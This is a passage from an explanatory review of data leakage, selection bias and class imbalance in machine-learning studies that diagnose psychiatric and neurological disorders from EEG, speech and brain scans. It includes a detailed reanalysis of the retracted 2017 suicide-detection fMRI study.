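Three other comparisons used EEG. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) used data from 121 children, about half of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance* (Lee, Cheon and colleagues, 2023) used data from 77 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 58 controls. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) provides a neurological comparison, using data from 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment.

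| Data | People | Model | Record-level accuracy | Patient-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, Warsaw | 28 | Decision trees | 97.5% | 64.7% |
| Schizophrenia, Budapest | 77 | Decision trees | 94.4% | 64.9% |
| Schizophrenia, Moscow | 84 | Decision trees | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| ADHD | 121 | Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| ADHD | 121 | Neural network | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| PTSD | 135 | Neural network (EEGNet) | 98.1% | 78.7% |
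| Alzheimer's disease | 98 | Neural network | 99.8% | 53.0% |

With record-level splits, the decision trees looked equally good in all three schizophrenia datasets. The Moscow recordings, which came from adolescents, were much easier to classify than the others when the data were split by patient. A leak can therefore hide real differences between datasets as well as inflate accuracy.

The PTSD study by Lee and colleagues includes a control in which they used each person's one minute of EEG as a single row. The two kinds of split were then equivalent, and EEGNet's accuracy was about 75% with both. The gap appeared when they cut the minute into segments. When neighbouring segments overlapped by 75%, so that training and test rows shared some data, record-level accuracy rose to 99.8%. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since they counted correct segments in the record-level test but correct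 people in the patient-level test, where a person was correct if more than 60% of their segments were.

Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude from their ADHD network's small gap that networks trained on raw EEG resist this leak. But the PTSD and Alzheimer's networks also used raw EEG, and their gaps were 19 and 47 points. Those two were trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, whereas the ADHD network's training ended when its results on held-back children stopped improving, possibly before it had learned to recognise individuals. Its advantage on new children is also uncertain, because its AUC of 0.72 was no higher than the support vector machine's.

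Pretraining on large EEG collections does not prevent this leakage from inflating accuracy either. Racz and Csukly tested a pretrained EEG network on the three schizophrenia datasets, and record-level splits raised its accuracy by 13 to 29 points.

A leak can have little effect on accuracy when most participants are healthy. Sha, Qualter and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Detection*, trained a nearest-neighbour model on voice recordings with and without speakers shared between the training and test sets. The overlap raised accuracy only from 65% to 67%, but it raised sensitivity from 42% to 60%.

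Two 2026 audits of diagnostic models for Parkinson's disease, another neurological condition, found the same problem. Datta and Miranda Soberanis examined 195 voice recordings from 32 people, and the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 with a patient-level split. The two analyses also weighted the groups differently, which may explain part of the drop. Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, cut the brain scans of 40 people into thousands of slices. Accuracy was nearly 100% with a record-level split and 60 to 81% with patient-level splits. The patient-level range is very rough, because the basic test set had only four people and Rahman selected another split for its high result. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites a study of brain slices in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the researchers split by person instead of by slice.

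The mistake is common. Racz and Csukly checked 95 papers on recognising schizophrenia from EEG and found that 41 split the data by record rather than by person. Six of the papers tried both kinds of split on the same data. Their average accuracy was 99% when they split by record and 88% when they split by person, but none of them attributed the drop to leakage.

Estimates of how many speech studies have this leak depend on how strictly reviewers count. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, found data from test patients in the training set in at least six of 66 papers on DAIC-WOZ and could not rule it out in another 16. Sha and colleagues counted 12 of 25 speech studies, but they included studies at high risk of a leak, some of them only because the training and validation curves looked suspiciously alike.

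### Models for patients they already know

Some models are meant to make predictions about the same patients they were trained on. A phone app might learn from a patient's first three months and then warn of a relapse in the fourth. Testing on the same person is reasonable here, but splitting the days at random is still wrong. Adjacent days are similar, so the model can infer Tuesday's data from Monday's and Wednesday's, but in real use, data from later days would not be available. Researchers should train on earlier data and test on later data. For EEG, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends splitting by session or block, because recordings made close together share slow drifts in the signal.

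Recognising a person is not enough to get every answer right if their label changes, for example if they are depressed on some days and well on others. Epilepsy gives an idea of how much this matters, because seizures also come and go in the same patient. In Brookshire and colleagues' seizure data, a record-level split raised accuracy from 65% to 79%, a much smaller gap than for Alzheimer's disease.

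Direct comparisons of record-level and person-level splits for phone and wearable data come mostly from outside psychiatry. Datta and Miranda Soberanis predicted symptom severity from 5,875 voice recordings made at home by 42 people with Parkinson's disease. With a record-level split, the model explained about 10% of the variation in severity. For new people, it did slightly worse than predicting the average score for everyone. Psychiatric wearable datasets also contain repeated records from each person. The 76% accuracy in the wristband study of depression can describe new patients only if the researchers kept all of each person's data on the same side of the split.

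### Repeat visits and relatives

A leak can also affect only part of a dataset. Suppose some patients came back for a second scan a year later, and the researchers treated the two visits as different people. If a is the accuracy for new people, r the share of test records with a partner in the training set, and q the chance that the model recognises the partner, accuracy rises by about

r × q × (1 − a)

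With a = 60% and q = 90%, the gain is 3.6 points if a tenth of the test records have a partner and 36 points if all of them do. A few overlooked repeat visits therefore have a limited effect, whereas cutting every patient's recording into segments affects every test record.

Recordings from two relatives are less alike than two recordings of one person, so q should be lower. Having relatives in both the training and test sets can also either raise or lower the measured accuracy. Recognising the family helps the model if two siblings both have schizophrenia, but leads it to the wrong answer if the researchers recruited a patient's healthy sister as a control.

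In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that putting photographs of a patient's two eyes on different sides of the split raised the average AUC by only 0.012. On average across the diseases, 44% of affected patients had the disease in only one eye, so a model that copied the label from the other eye would often have been wrong.

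### Scaling, imputation and scanner harmonisation

Researchers often process the whole dataset, including the test patients, before training. This is also leakage, and its size depends mainly on whether the processing uses the diagnoses.

Scaling features with the test patients' data included usually has little effect on test results. Scaling subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all features have a similar range. In five-fold cross-validation of 80 people, including the 16 test people typically moves the average by only about 0.06 standard deviations, and the shift is the same for patients and controls. Logistic regression without a penalty gives exactly the same predictions either way, because its weights adjust to cancel the change. With a penalty, the predictions change slightly.

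Some other steps that ignore the diagnoses are similarly harmless. Datta and Miranda Soberanis kept the gene measurements that varied most among 59 people, and it made no difference whether they chose them before or after the split. (Choosing measurements by how well they separate the groups is a different matter and inflates results heavily.)

Imputation, which fills in missing values, can reveal a test patient's diagnosis if it uses the diagnosis to compute those values. Suppose ten blood markers are pure noise and each is missing at random for 30% of the people. If the researchers fill each gap with the marker's average across the whole dataset, the filled values are the same for patients and controls, so they reveal nothing about the diagnosis. If they instead use the average of the person's own diagnostic group, a decision tree can learn that one exact value means "patient" and another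 means "control". About 97% of people have at least one filled value, so accuracy on pure noise can reach almost 99%. More advanced methods, which predict a missing value from the other columns, have the same fault if the diagnosis is one of those columns.

Imputing missing values on the whole dataset before splitting it should have little effect on test accuracy if the imputation ignores the diagnoses, unless a great deal of data is missing. Cearns and colleagues warn that imputing before the split inevitably leads to highly accurate test predictions, which is too strong for this kind of imputation.

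Scanner harmonisation is harder to judge. A common method, ComBat, estimates how much each scanner shifts and stretches every measurement, then removes those effects. Researchers often give it the diagnoses as well, to keep it from removing real differences between patients and controls. If they fit it on everyone, the test participants' diagnoses help determine the corrected values. The risk is greatest when one scanner supplied most of the patients, because the method must then estimate how much of that scanner's difference is due to the disorder. The procedure would also be useless in a clinic, since it needs the diagnosis that the model is supposed to provide. Harmonisation without the diagnoses should inflate accuracy very little, and it may lower accuracy when most patients come from one scanner, because it may remove part of the disorder's effect.

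### Interviews in a language model's training data

A patient-level split keeps test patients out of only the training that the researchers do themselves. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, left out one participant at a time from E-DAIC, the extended version of DAIC-WOZ. One of their inputs was a depression score from gpt-oss-120b, a language model that they did not train on the interviews. If its developer's training data had included the transcripts, the score for a left-out participant would still have come from a model trained on that participant's interview.

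This matters because many studies use the same interviews. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates for recognising depression from language came from DAIC-WOZ or a dataset derived from it.

The risk that a language model was trained on these interviews is probably modest. According to *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the University of Southern California releases them only under a data use agreement, so an ordinary copy of the web should not contain the full set. A model could still have been trained on excerpts quoted in papers, or on files that someone uploaded without permission. Posts from public forums, which researchers also use to study depression, are much more likely to be in its training data.

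If the language model's training data included a test patient's transcript together with their questionnaire score, the model could reproduce the score from memory. The transcript alone contains information about how the patient talks, but not about whether they were depressed.

Researchers can rarely check whether a model was trained on data from test patients, because many developers do not publish their training data. Some tests measure whether a text is unusually predictable to the model, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that these signals can be weak in modern language models and sensitive to small changes in wording. Nobody appears to have measured how much training on test patients' data inflates results on psychiatric datasets.

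### Split first, then fit

The remedy is to assign each person to one side before doing anything else, and then to fit every step on the training side only:

1. Give each person one identifier across all visits, sites and folders. One public EEG dataset uses the same numbers for its patients and its controls, so *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* (2026) combined each number with the diagnosis. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a person with two numbers can end up on both sides.
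2. Put repeat visits and close relatives into one group. *CRCC* (2026), a study of EEG from several sites, kept all of a person's sessions together in this way.
3. Assign whole groups to the training or test set, or to the parts of a cross-validation, with a similar share of patients in each. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) used a standard tool for this, StratifiedGroupKFold. Datta and Miranda Soberanis warn that with the related tool GroupKFold, shuffling the rows does not produce a new split, so "repeated" cross-validation may repeat the same one.
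4. Calculate the averages for scaling, the values for imputation and the scanner corrections from the training people. Apply those stored numbers to the test people without recalculating them. In cross-validation, repeat this step in every round.
5. To choose settings or decide when to stop training, split the training people again, also by person.
6. Combine the predictions for each test person's segments into one, and count people instead of segments.

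Reporting results for each person also shows how much a model's accuracy varies between people. In an EEG-like example with 30 people and 20 segments each, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an accuracy of 97% with a record-level split and 71% when leaving out one person at a time. Individual accuracies in the second case ranged from 50% to 95%.

As a final check, the researchers can confirm that no identifier appears in both the training and test sets, then shuffle the diagnoses between people and rerun the whole analysis. With two groups of equal size, accuracy should average about 50% over many shuffles. If the average is well above that, information about people in the test set is still reaching the model.

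## Features, settings and participants chosen by their results

A patient-level split puts all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set, but researchers can still change the model after looking at the test results. They may try other features, another penalty or another rule for excluding poor scans, then keep the version that scores best on the test set. The test data have then influenced the choice of model, so they serve as training data even if they were not used to fit it.

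### The best of 50 useless models

Suppose a team tests 50 models on 17 patients and 17 controls, and every model only guesses. Each one classifies 17 of the 34 people correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9 people, or 8.6 percentage points. A single guessing model gets 24 or more right (at least 70%) only 1.2% of the time. With 50 independent models, the chance that at least one does so is

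1 − 0.9878⁵⁰ = 46%

If we repeat the whole exercise many times, the best of the 50 averages 69%. For other numbers of models and people, a good approximation is

best accuracy = 50% + z × 50% / √n

where n is the number of test people and z is how far the highest of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000.

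| Useless models tried | Best accuracy, 34 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 55% | 52% |
| 50 | 69% | 58% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 61% | 55% |

The same amount of searching therefore inflates accuracy far more in small studies than in large ones, which is one reason published accuracy falls as samples grow. In practice, 50 versions of one analysis are rarely independent. Two models that differ in a single setting make mostly the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller than in the table. But software that searches for good settings can easily try thousands of versions.

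### Selecting features on the full dataset

Feature selection is a search of this kind and often happens before cross-validation starts. In the earlier example of 1,000 noise markers in 40 patients and 40 controls, about 50 markers passed the 5% threshold, with an average difference of 0.52 standard deviations.

The researchers then run five-fold cross-validation using only those 50 markers. The 16 people in each test part contributed to the differences used to select the markers, so the patients and controls among them also differ by 0.52 standard deviations on average. The cross-validated accuracy is therefore about 97%, the same as without cross-validation. If the researchers instead select the markers again in each round, using only the 64 training people, accuracy averages 50%.

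Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, compared selecting features before cross-validation with selecting them inside it. They used EEG recordings from 58 people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 controls, with 5,940 features per person. Selecting features on everyone's data beforehand gave an average accuracy of 77% with one type of model and 80% with another. Both fell to 68% when selection took place inside cross-validation.

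One feature-selection method, taken from a published study of antidepressant response, draws a random 80% of the people 100 times and keeps the features that differ significantly between the groups in most of the draws. Over 100 draws, every person takes part in the selection, so nobody is left to test the model on. In simulated data, this inflated the accuracy, and the inflation grew with the number of features kept. With the strictest threshold, accuracy was 78 to 79% when features were selected on everyone and 68 to 71% when the test people were set aside first. With the loosest threshold, these figures were 83 to 85% and about 50%.

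Selecting features on the full dataset inflates performance most when the true signal is weak. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, used connections between brain regions to predict three characteristics of several hundred young people. For age, which brain scans predict well, selecting features this way raised the correlation between predicted and true values only from 0.80 to 0.83. For attention problems, it raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.48, making a model with almost no predictive power look publishable. The largest of their four datasets, with nearly 8,000 people, was the least affected.

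The inflation can also be small. In *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers*, a study of who will develop Alzheimer's disease, the same mistake raised one result from 0.737 to 0.773.

In *Genomic Machine Learning Meta-regression*, Barnett, Onete and colleagues (2022) checked whether studies predicting disorders from genetic data had used the test participants to select genetic variants. They reviewed 41 studies containing 77 models, 14 of them psychiatric, and found this mistake in 44% of the studies. Most often, researchers had selected variants by comparing patients with controls in the whole dataset, and only then split it into training and test sets. After adjustment for other differences between studies, the mistake was associated with an AUC about 0.16 to 0.18 higher. Because the comparison is between different studies, some of that gap may come from other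 weaknesses that accompany the mistake.

Barnett and colleagues also found that 56% of the studies had used test participants' data to tune settings. Larger training sets were associated with higher AUCs only in the studies that had not.

### 91% accuracy in 34 people

In the best-known psychiatric case, the psychologist Marcel Just and colleagues reported in 2017 that a model could recognise young adults with suicidal thoughts from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They scanned 79 people while they thought about 30 words, such as "death", "trouble" and "carefree". The main analysis included only 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 17 controls, all with scans clear enough for a computer to work out which word the person was thinking about. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the model correctly classified 15 of the 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16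 of the 17 controls, an accuracy of 91%.

That model used only six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. The team chose them with a stepwise search, which starts with the single most useful word, adds the word that helps most, and continues until another word lowers the accuracy. There are 593,775 ways to choose six words from 30 and 53,130 ways to choose five regions from 25, which together make about 32 billion combinations. A guessing model gets at least 31 of 34 people (91%) right about four times in ten million. If every combination performed no better than guessing, roughly 12,000 of them would still reach that accuracy. A stepwise search examines a few hundred combinations at most, but it builds each one on the luckiest so far, so it moves towards the high scores.

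Verstynen and Körding (2021), in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI*, reran the analysis with the data and code that Just's team had published. They noticed that the team had used one fixed set of words and regions in all 34 rounds. If the search had taken place separately in each round, without the left-out person, it would almost certainly have chosen different sets. They then removed the selection step by step:

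| Words | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The six selected | The five selected | 91% |
| The six selected | All | 65% |
| All 30 | The five selected | 59% |
| All 30 | All | 41% |
| One, from a new search | Two, from a new search | 32% |

Their attempt to repeat the team's procedure selected the word "vitality", which was not among the original six, and two regions, only one of which was among the original five. The results below 50% don't indicate a reversed signal, because leave-one-out accuracy often falls below chance when the data contain little signal.

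Verstynen and Körding conclude that the data do not support the reported ability to tell the groups apart. They are right about the reported 91% accuracy, but their own figure of 41% is weak evidence that the scans contain no signal. With 34 people, its standard error is more than 8 points, and adding hundreds of uninformative values can make a few useful ones hard to detect. If the true accuracy were 60%, a test on 34 people would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

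In another reanalysis, *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry*, Dukart and three colleagues (2021) changed six of the settings one at a time, including the minimum size of a cluster of brain points and whether to leave out the visual areas at the back of the brain. All six were already at the value that gave the highest accuracy, and even small changes often lowered it a lot. If each setting had just two options, the chance that six arbitrary choices would all be the best ones would be 1 in 64.

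The paper and code don't describe any search over the six settings, although it may look as if the team had tuned them all. A more innocent explanation is that the team selected the words and regions after fixing the settings, so the selection fitted the data as those settings had prepared them. Any change to the settings would then lower the accuracy, even if nobody had tried an alternative. Either way, the 91% accuracy depends on details that should hardly matter if the signal were strong.

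### The test on 21 more ideators

Just's team answered the charge of overfitting by pointing to a test on the 21 ideators whose scans had been too noisy for the main analysis. They had applied the finished model to these participants unchanged and reported an accuracy of 87%.

The 87% accuracy is for those 21 ideators and the same 17 controls as in the main analysis. The model correctly classified 17 of the ideators and, again, 16 of the controls, but the team had already used those controls to choose the model's words and regions and to train it. As Dukart and colleagues point out, the team did not include the 24 controls it had excluded earlier. Without them, nobody can tell whether the model detected suicidal thoughts or noisy scans, because a model that labelled every noisy scan "ideator" would have been right about all 21.

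A second result from the same people is more informative. Another model separated the original 17 ideators into those who had attempted suicide and those who had not with 94% accuracy. When it was tested on the 21 new ideators, with both attempters and non-attempters new to it, it classified 13 correctly, or about 62%. Random guessing would get at least 13 right 19% of the time.

The journal's reviewers had raised similar objections before publication, according to review records described in Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place*. One reviewer called the 34 participants "cherry-picked" from the 79. Another, who at first welcomed the 87% result, asked for an independent replication without "fudge factors". The editor rejected the manuscript in July 2017 but offered to reconsider it if the team replicated the result in new people. The journal published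 it that October without such data. The findings then helped Just and a co-author win a five-year, $3.8 million grant for a larger study.

### The retraction and the new study

Verstynen and Körding submitted their critique in 2020. The team retracted the article in April 2023. In the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans*, the team acknowledged that the stepwise method had overestimated the accuracy because the features "were tuned to that particular dataset". The team also announced a future publication with new data. In comments to Retraction Watch, Just said that the error had exaggerated the main finding but that "the main effect is present and clearly reliable".

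Just, Mason and colleagues published the new study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self*, in March 2026. According to *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026), it included 89 ideators and 65 controls, after the team excluded 77 other people whose attention wandered in the scanner. The accuracy was about 57 to 61%.

The 61% result is at least 30 points below the retracted one. It may be no better than calling all 154 people ideators, which would be 58% accurate. If the figures are balanced accuracies, however, 61% is about 2.7 standard errors above chance, which would be decent evidence of a small difference between the groups.

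In the new study, only the suicide-related words separated the groups, and positive and negative words did no better than chance. In the 2017 model, five of the six words were positive or negative, including "good", "praise" and "cruelty", and only "death" was suicide-related. So there may well be an effect, but it is much smaller than the original one and mostly involves other words.

### Nested cross-validation

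Researchers with few patients can still choose features and settings from their data, provided that the choice takes place inside each training set. Nested cross-validation does this with one cross-validation inside another. Suppose the team with 80 people wants to choose between 20 versions of its blood-marker model, made up of four numbers of markers and five strengths of penalty:

1. Split the 80 people into five outer parts of 16, each with eight patients and eight controls.
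2. Set one outer part aside. The other 64 people are the training set for this round.
3. Split the 64 into four inner parts of 16. For each of the 20 versions, select the markers and train the model on three inner parts, then test it on the fourth. Repeat until each inner part has served as the test, and average the results.
4. Take the version with the best average. Select its markers again and train it on all 64 people.
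5. Test that model once on the 16 people set aside in step 2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer parts, and calculate the accuracy from all 80 outer predictions.

The team trains 20 × 4 + 1 = 81 models in each outer round, or 405 in total. It should not report the winning version's inner accuracy, which is biased upward because it is the highest of 20. The outer accuracy does not have this bias, as simulations by Vabalas and colleagues confirmed.

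The five outer rounds may choose five different versions of the model with different markers, so the result also reflects the selection method. The team runs steps 3 and 4 on all 80 people to get a model for use.

In the suicide study, this would have given an unbiased but imprecise estimate of accuracy. Verstynen and Körding thought the sample was too small for a completely unbiased selection of features, but that is true only if the aim is one fixed list of words. The selected words would probably have differed between the 34 rounds, which would have been a warning against presenting six of them as a marker of suicidal thinking.

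### Choices between runs

A nested procedure covers only the choices that the researchers have written into the program. Suppose a team runs the procedure and gets 54%. They change how they correct the blood samples for age, run it again and get 57%. After a few more changes they get 61% and write the paper. Each run was technically correct, but the reported accuracy is the best of several. With 80 people, the best of ten independent runs of random guessing would be about 59% on average.

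Researchers can easily choose features, settings or participants by their results without noticing. They look for mistakes in their code when a result is disappointing, and tend to stop looking when it is good. Fixing a real mistake is right, but if they check only the bad results, the mistakes that raise accuracy will stay in the code.

The same applies to excluding participants. Suppose a model classifies 24 of 40 people correctly, or 60%. The researchers look at the scans of the 16 it got wrong, find that six had moved in the scanner, and exclude those six. The accuracy is now 24 of 34, or 71%. Each exclusion has a good reason, but the researchers did not check the scans of the other 24 people for similar movement. They can avoid this bias by setting a limit for movement before training and applying it to everyone, without knowing the diagnoses or the predictions.

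Just's team excluded participants using a rule that ignored which group they were in, which protects against this bias. However, they had to exclude more than half of the people they scanned, and a model trained on the rest may not work for patients who find it hard to concentrate.

### One public dataset, many teams

The same problem arises when many teams use one public dataset. If 50 teams each test one model on the same people, the best result is as inflated as if one team had tested all 50 models. Nested cross-validation cannot prevent this, because each team's cross-validation covers only the models that team tried.

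The best published results on the DAIC-WOZ depression interviews may be partly due to luck, since Ishikawa and Duke cite 73 published estimates. If 73 models guessed at random on 189 people in two equal groups, the best accuracy would be about 59%, rather than the 50% expected from a single model. Many teams test on a much smaller part of the dataset, where luck can raise the best score further, and unpublished attempts increase the number of models tested.

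Later teams may take the method that did best on DAIC-WOZ in earlier papers and adjust it. Because that method was chosen partly by its results on the test participants, these teams can report an inflated result even if they follow every rule within their own study.

It is hard to measure how much psychiatric researchers have chosen features, settings and participants by their results. Many autism studies use ABIDE, a shared collection of brain scans from many sites. According to *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, accuracies for autism range from 60% to 90%, depending on the sample size, the cross-validation scheme and the brain features. Choosing by results could produce such a wide range, but so could real differences between the samples. The clearest check is to apply the leading methods to people whose data none of the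 teams could have used.

### Locked test sets and preregistration

A locked test set is data from a group of people that the researchers set aside at the start and use once, after every choice is final. It guards against overfitting through the choices researchers make between runs, as well as those built into the program. It works best if somebody outside the team keeps the diagnoses, so that nobody on the team can look at them early. If the team dislikes the result, changes the model and tests it again, the set is no longer locked. With 34 people in the set, a single extra try raises the expected best accuracy of models that perform at chance from 50% to 55%.

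A claim of high accuracy can be tested on few people, so the usual objection that small studies cannot spare the patients does not always hold. If the suicide model had really been 91% accurate, it would have had a 98% chance of classifying at least 24 of 30 new people correctly, compared with less than 0.1% for a model that was guessing. Testing it on 15 new people with suicidal ideation and 15 new controls, much as the reviewers had asked, could therefore have distinguished between the two in 2017. More modest claims require larger samples. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 61% accuracy from guessing at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 160 people.

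Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before the test. For a diagnostic model, the plan should name the features or the exact procedure for selecting them, the settings, the rules for excluding people, the measure of accuracy and the result that would count as success. Dukart and colleagues consider preregistration essential for the final stage, in which researchers collect new data to validate a finished model.

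A preregistered plan is much less convincing when the team already has the data, since they may know from earlier work which features do well. It also doesn't correct a bad method. A team could preregister feature selection on the full dataset, follow the plan exactly and still get 97% accuracy from noise. A plan to "remove poor-quality scans" still leaves the team to decide which scans to remove.

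### Frozen models and hidden labels

Researchers can also publish the finished model, including its weights, its cut-off and the code that prepares the data. Anyone with suitable patients can then test it, and the original team can no longer adjust it to each new group. Until someone runs that test, publication is not evidence that the model works. If a paper lists only the selected features, other teams must train their own version, and if that version fails, the original researchers can attribute the failure to differences between the two versions.

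Just's team deserves credit for sharing its code and much of its data, which allowed outsiders to find the error. Almost three years passed between the critique and the retraction, longer than it would have taken to test a frozen model on 30 new participants.

Competitions with hidden labels offer the strongest protection against choosing by results, because the teams never see the test participants' diagnoses. In the 2018 depression competition, the winner reached a balanced accuracy of 65% on 448 hidden scans. If all 49 teams had guessed at random, the best score would have averaged about 55%, so the winner's result is well beyond what luck and the number of entries can explain.

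This protection weakens if the organisers report a score after every attempt. With 1,000 scored attempts on those 448 scans, guessing alone would produce a best result of about 58%, and teams could also learn from each score which changes to keep. Organisers can prevent most of this by limiting the number of attempts, or by giving scores on one group of people and deciding the winner on another. They also need hundreds of patients whose diagnoses nobody has published, which rules out most public psychiatric datasets.

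## When one diagnosis is much rarer than the other

The blood-marker example has as many patients as controls, but datasets drawn from the general population or from medical records usually contain far fewer patients than controls. With this class imbalance, a model can be very accurate without identifying any patients, and even a large dataset can have too few patients to measure sensitivity well. Training on equal groups avoids both problems, but the model's probabilities will then be wrong wherever the diagnosis is rarer.

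### High accuracy without finding a patient

A rule that calls everyone healthy looks better the rarer the disorder is. If 5% of people are ill, the rule is 95% accurate. *Multimodal Prediction of Psychosis in the Prospective MoBa Birth Cohort* (Birkenæs, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict psychosis from questionnaires that Norwegian adolescents filled in at age 14. Only 47 of the 22,952 adolescents later received a diagnosis, so calling everyone healthy would be 99.8% accurate.

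Accuracy can also mislead when the groups are closer in size. In the ADHD-200 competition of 2012, teams tried to recognise ADHD from brain scans. Zhang-James and colleagues report that the winning model was 61% accurate on held-out people, with a specificity of 94% and a sensitivity of 21%, meaning it missed about four in five of the children and young people with the disorder. Its balanced accuracy was 57.5%.

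### The rarer group limits the precision

Suppose a test set has ten patients and 190 controls, and the model detects eight of the patients. Its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94% (by Wilson's method, which works better for small counts than the standard-error formula). Another 10,000 controls would make the specificity estimate very precise but leave this interval unchanged.

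For results that compare the two groups, such as a difference in average cortisol, a simple formula gives the effective sample size:

effective size = 4 × patients × controls / (patients + controls)

The effective sample size is the size of the balanced dataset that would give an equally precise estimate of the difference between the groups, assuming the measurement varies equally in both. Ten patients and 190 controls have an effective sample size of 38. It can never exceed four times the number of patients, so adding more controls could raise it only to 40. The 22,952 adolescents in the Norwegian data have an effective sample size of about 188.

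Mild imbalance costs little. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry*, measured imbalance as the ratio of the larger group to the smaller. By that measure, the loss is:

| Larger group : smaller group | Effective size, as a share of all people |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 100% |
| 2 : 1 | 89% |
| 4 : 1 | 64% |
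| 9 : 1 | 36% |
| 19 : 1 | 19% |

Training requires more people for the same reason. In the earlier example of a model with 20 parameters and an AUC of about 0.76, the shrinkage formula gave a required sample of 796 people, half of them patients. If only 5% are ill and the AUC is the same, R² falls to about 0.045 and the required sample rises to about 3,900 people, including 195 patients.

### What a positive result means in a clinic

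When a patient tests positive, the doctor wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disorder. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who have the disorder. It depends on the prevalence, the share of all people tested who have the disorder.

Take a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and use it on 1,000 people:

| | 50% are ill | 5% are ill |
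|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 400 | 40 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 100 | 190 |
| Positive results that are right | 80% | 17% |
| Negative results that are right | 80% | 99% |

The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns. At 5% prevalence, 950 people are healthy, and the fifth of them who wrongly test positive far outnumber all the patients. Specificity would have to be about 96% for half of the positive results to be correct at this prevalence. The 99% figure for negative results is also less impressive than it looks, since 95% of people are healthy to begin with.

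The left-hand column corresponds to a case–control study with equal groups. The right-hand column is closer to screening in general practice, and a specialist clinic may fall between the two. A positive predictive value calculated from equal groups therefore applies to a clinic where half the people have the disorder.

In the psychosis study, 48 of 23,512 adolescents developed psychosis, and the best model based on a single group of predictors had a balanced accuracy of 67%. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 67%, only about one in 240 positive results would be correct. Such a model might help to choose people for a second, better test, as Birkenæs and colleagues propose.

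### Correcting a probability for prevalence

The same problem affects each predicted probability. A logistic regression trained on equal groups starts from the assumption that half of all people are ill, and its constant, b₀, carries that assumption into every prediction. To correct it, convert the probability into odds, which are the probability of illness divided by the probability of health. Bayes' rule then says

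odds after seeing the features = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more common these features are among patients than among controls. Only the "odds before" depend on prevalence, so we can take out the old ones and put in the new:

new odds = old odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

Suppose the model gives a patient an 80% probability of depression, and 5% of people in the clinic have it. The old odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The prevalence odds are 1 in training and 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19 in the clinic, so the new odds are 4/19, or 0.21. Converting back gives 0.21 / 1.21, about 17%. Other probabilities change as follows:

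| Probability after training on equal groups | At 20% prevalence | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| 99% | 96% | 84% | 50% |

In a logistic regression, the correction only requires subtracting one number from b₀. For a change in prevalence from 50% to 5%, that number is ln 19, or 2.94. Each person's score falls by the same amount, so the order of the scores and the AUC do not change.

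The correction assumes that the clinic's prevalence is known. If it is 10% rather than 5%, the patient's corrected probability should be 31%. The correction also assumes that patients and healthy people in the clinic resemble those in the study, which is doubtful when researchers have recruited severe cases and unusually healthy controls. The formula does not correct overfitting, so a model whose scores are twice as extreme as they should be will still have that fault afterwards.

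Without a calibration check, nobody would notice that the prevalence is wrong. Morgado cites a review of psychiatric brain-imaging models in which none of the studies had checked calibration.

### Four ways to balance the training set

Many researchers respond to imbalance by changing the training set. Suppose it has 20 patients and 180 controls.

Random undersampling keeps all 20 patients, draws 20 controls at random and discards the other 160, and the model trains on the remaining 40 people. The effective size falls from 72 to 40, so this method loses information.

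Random oversampling keeps everyone and draws patients again at random, with replacement, until there are 180 patient rows. The model trains on 360 rows, in which each patient appears nine times on average.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) also adds 160 patient rows, but it creates new ones instead of copying:

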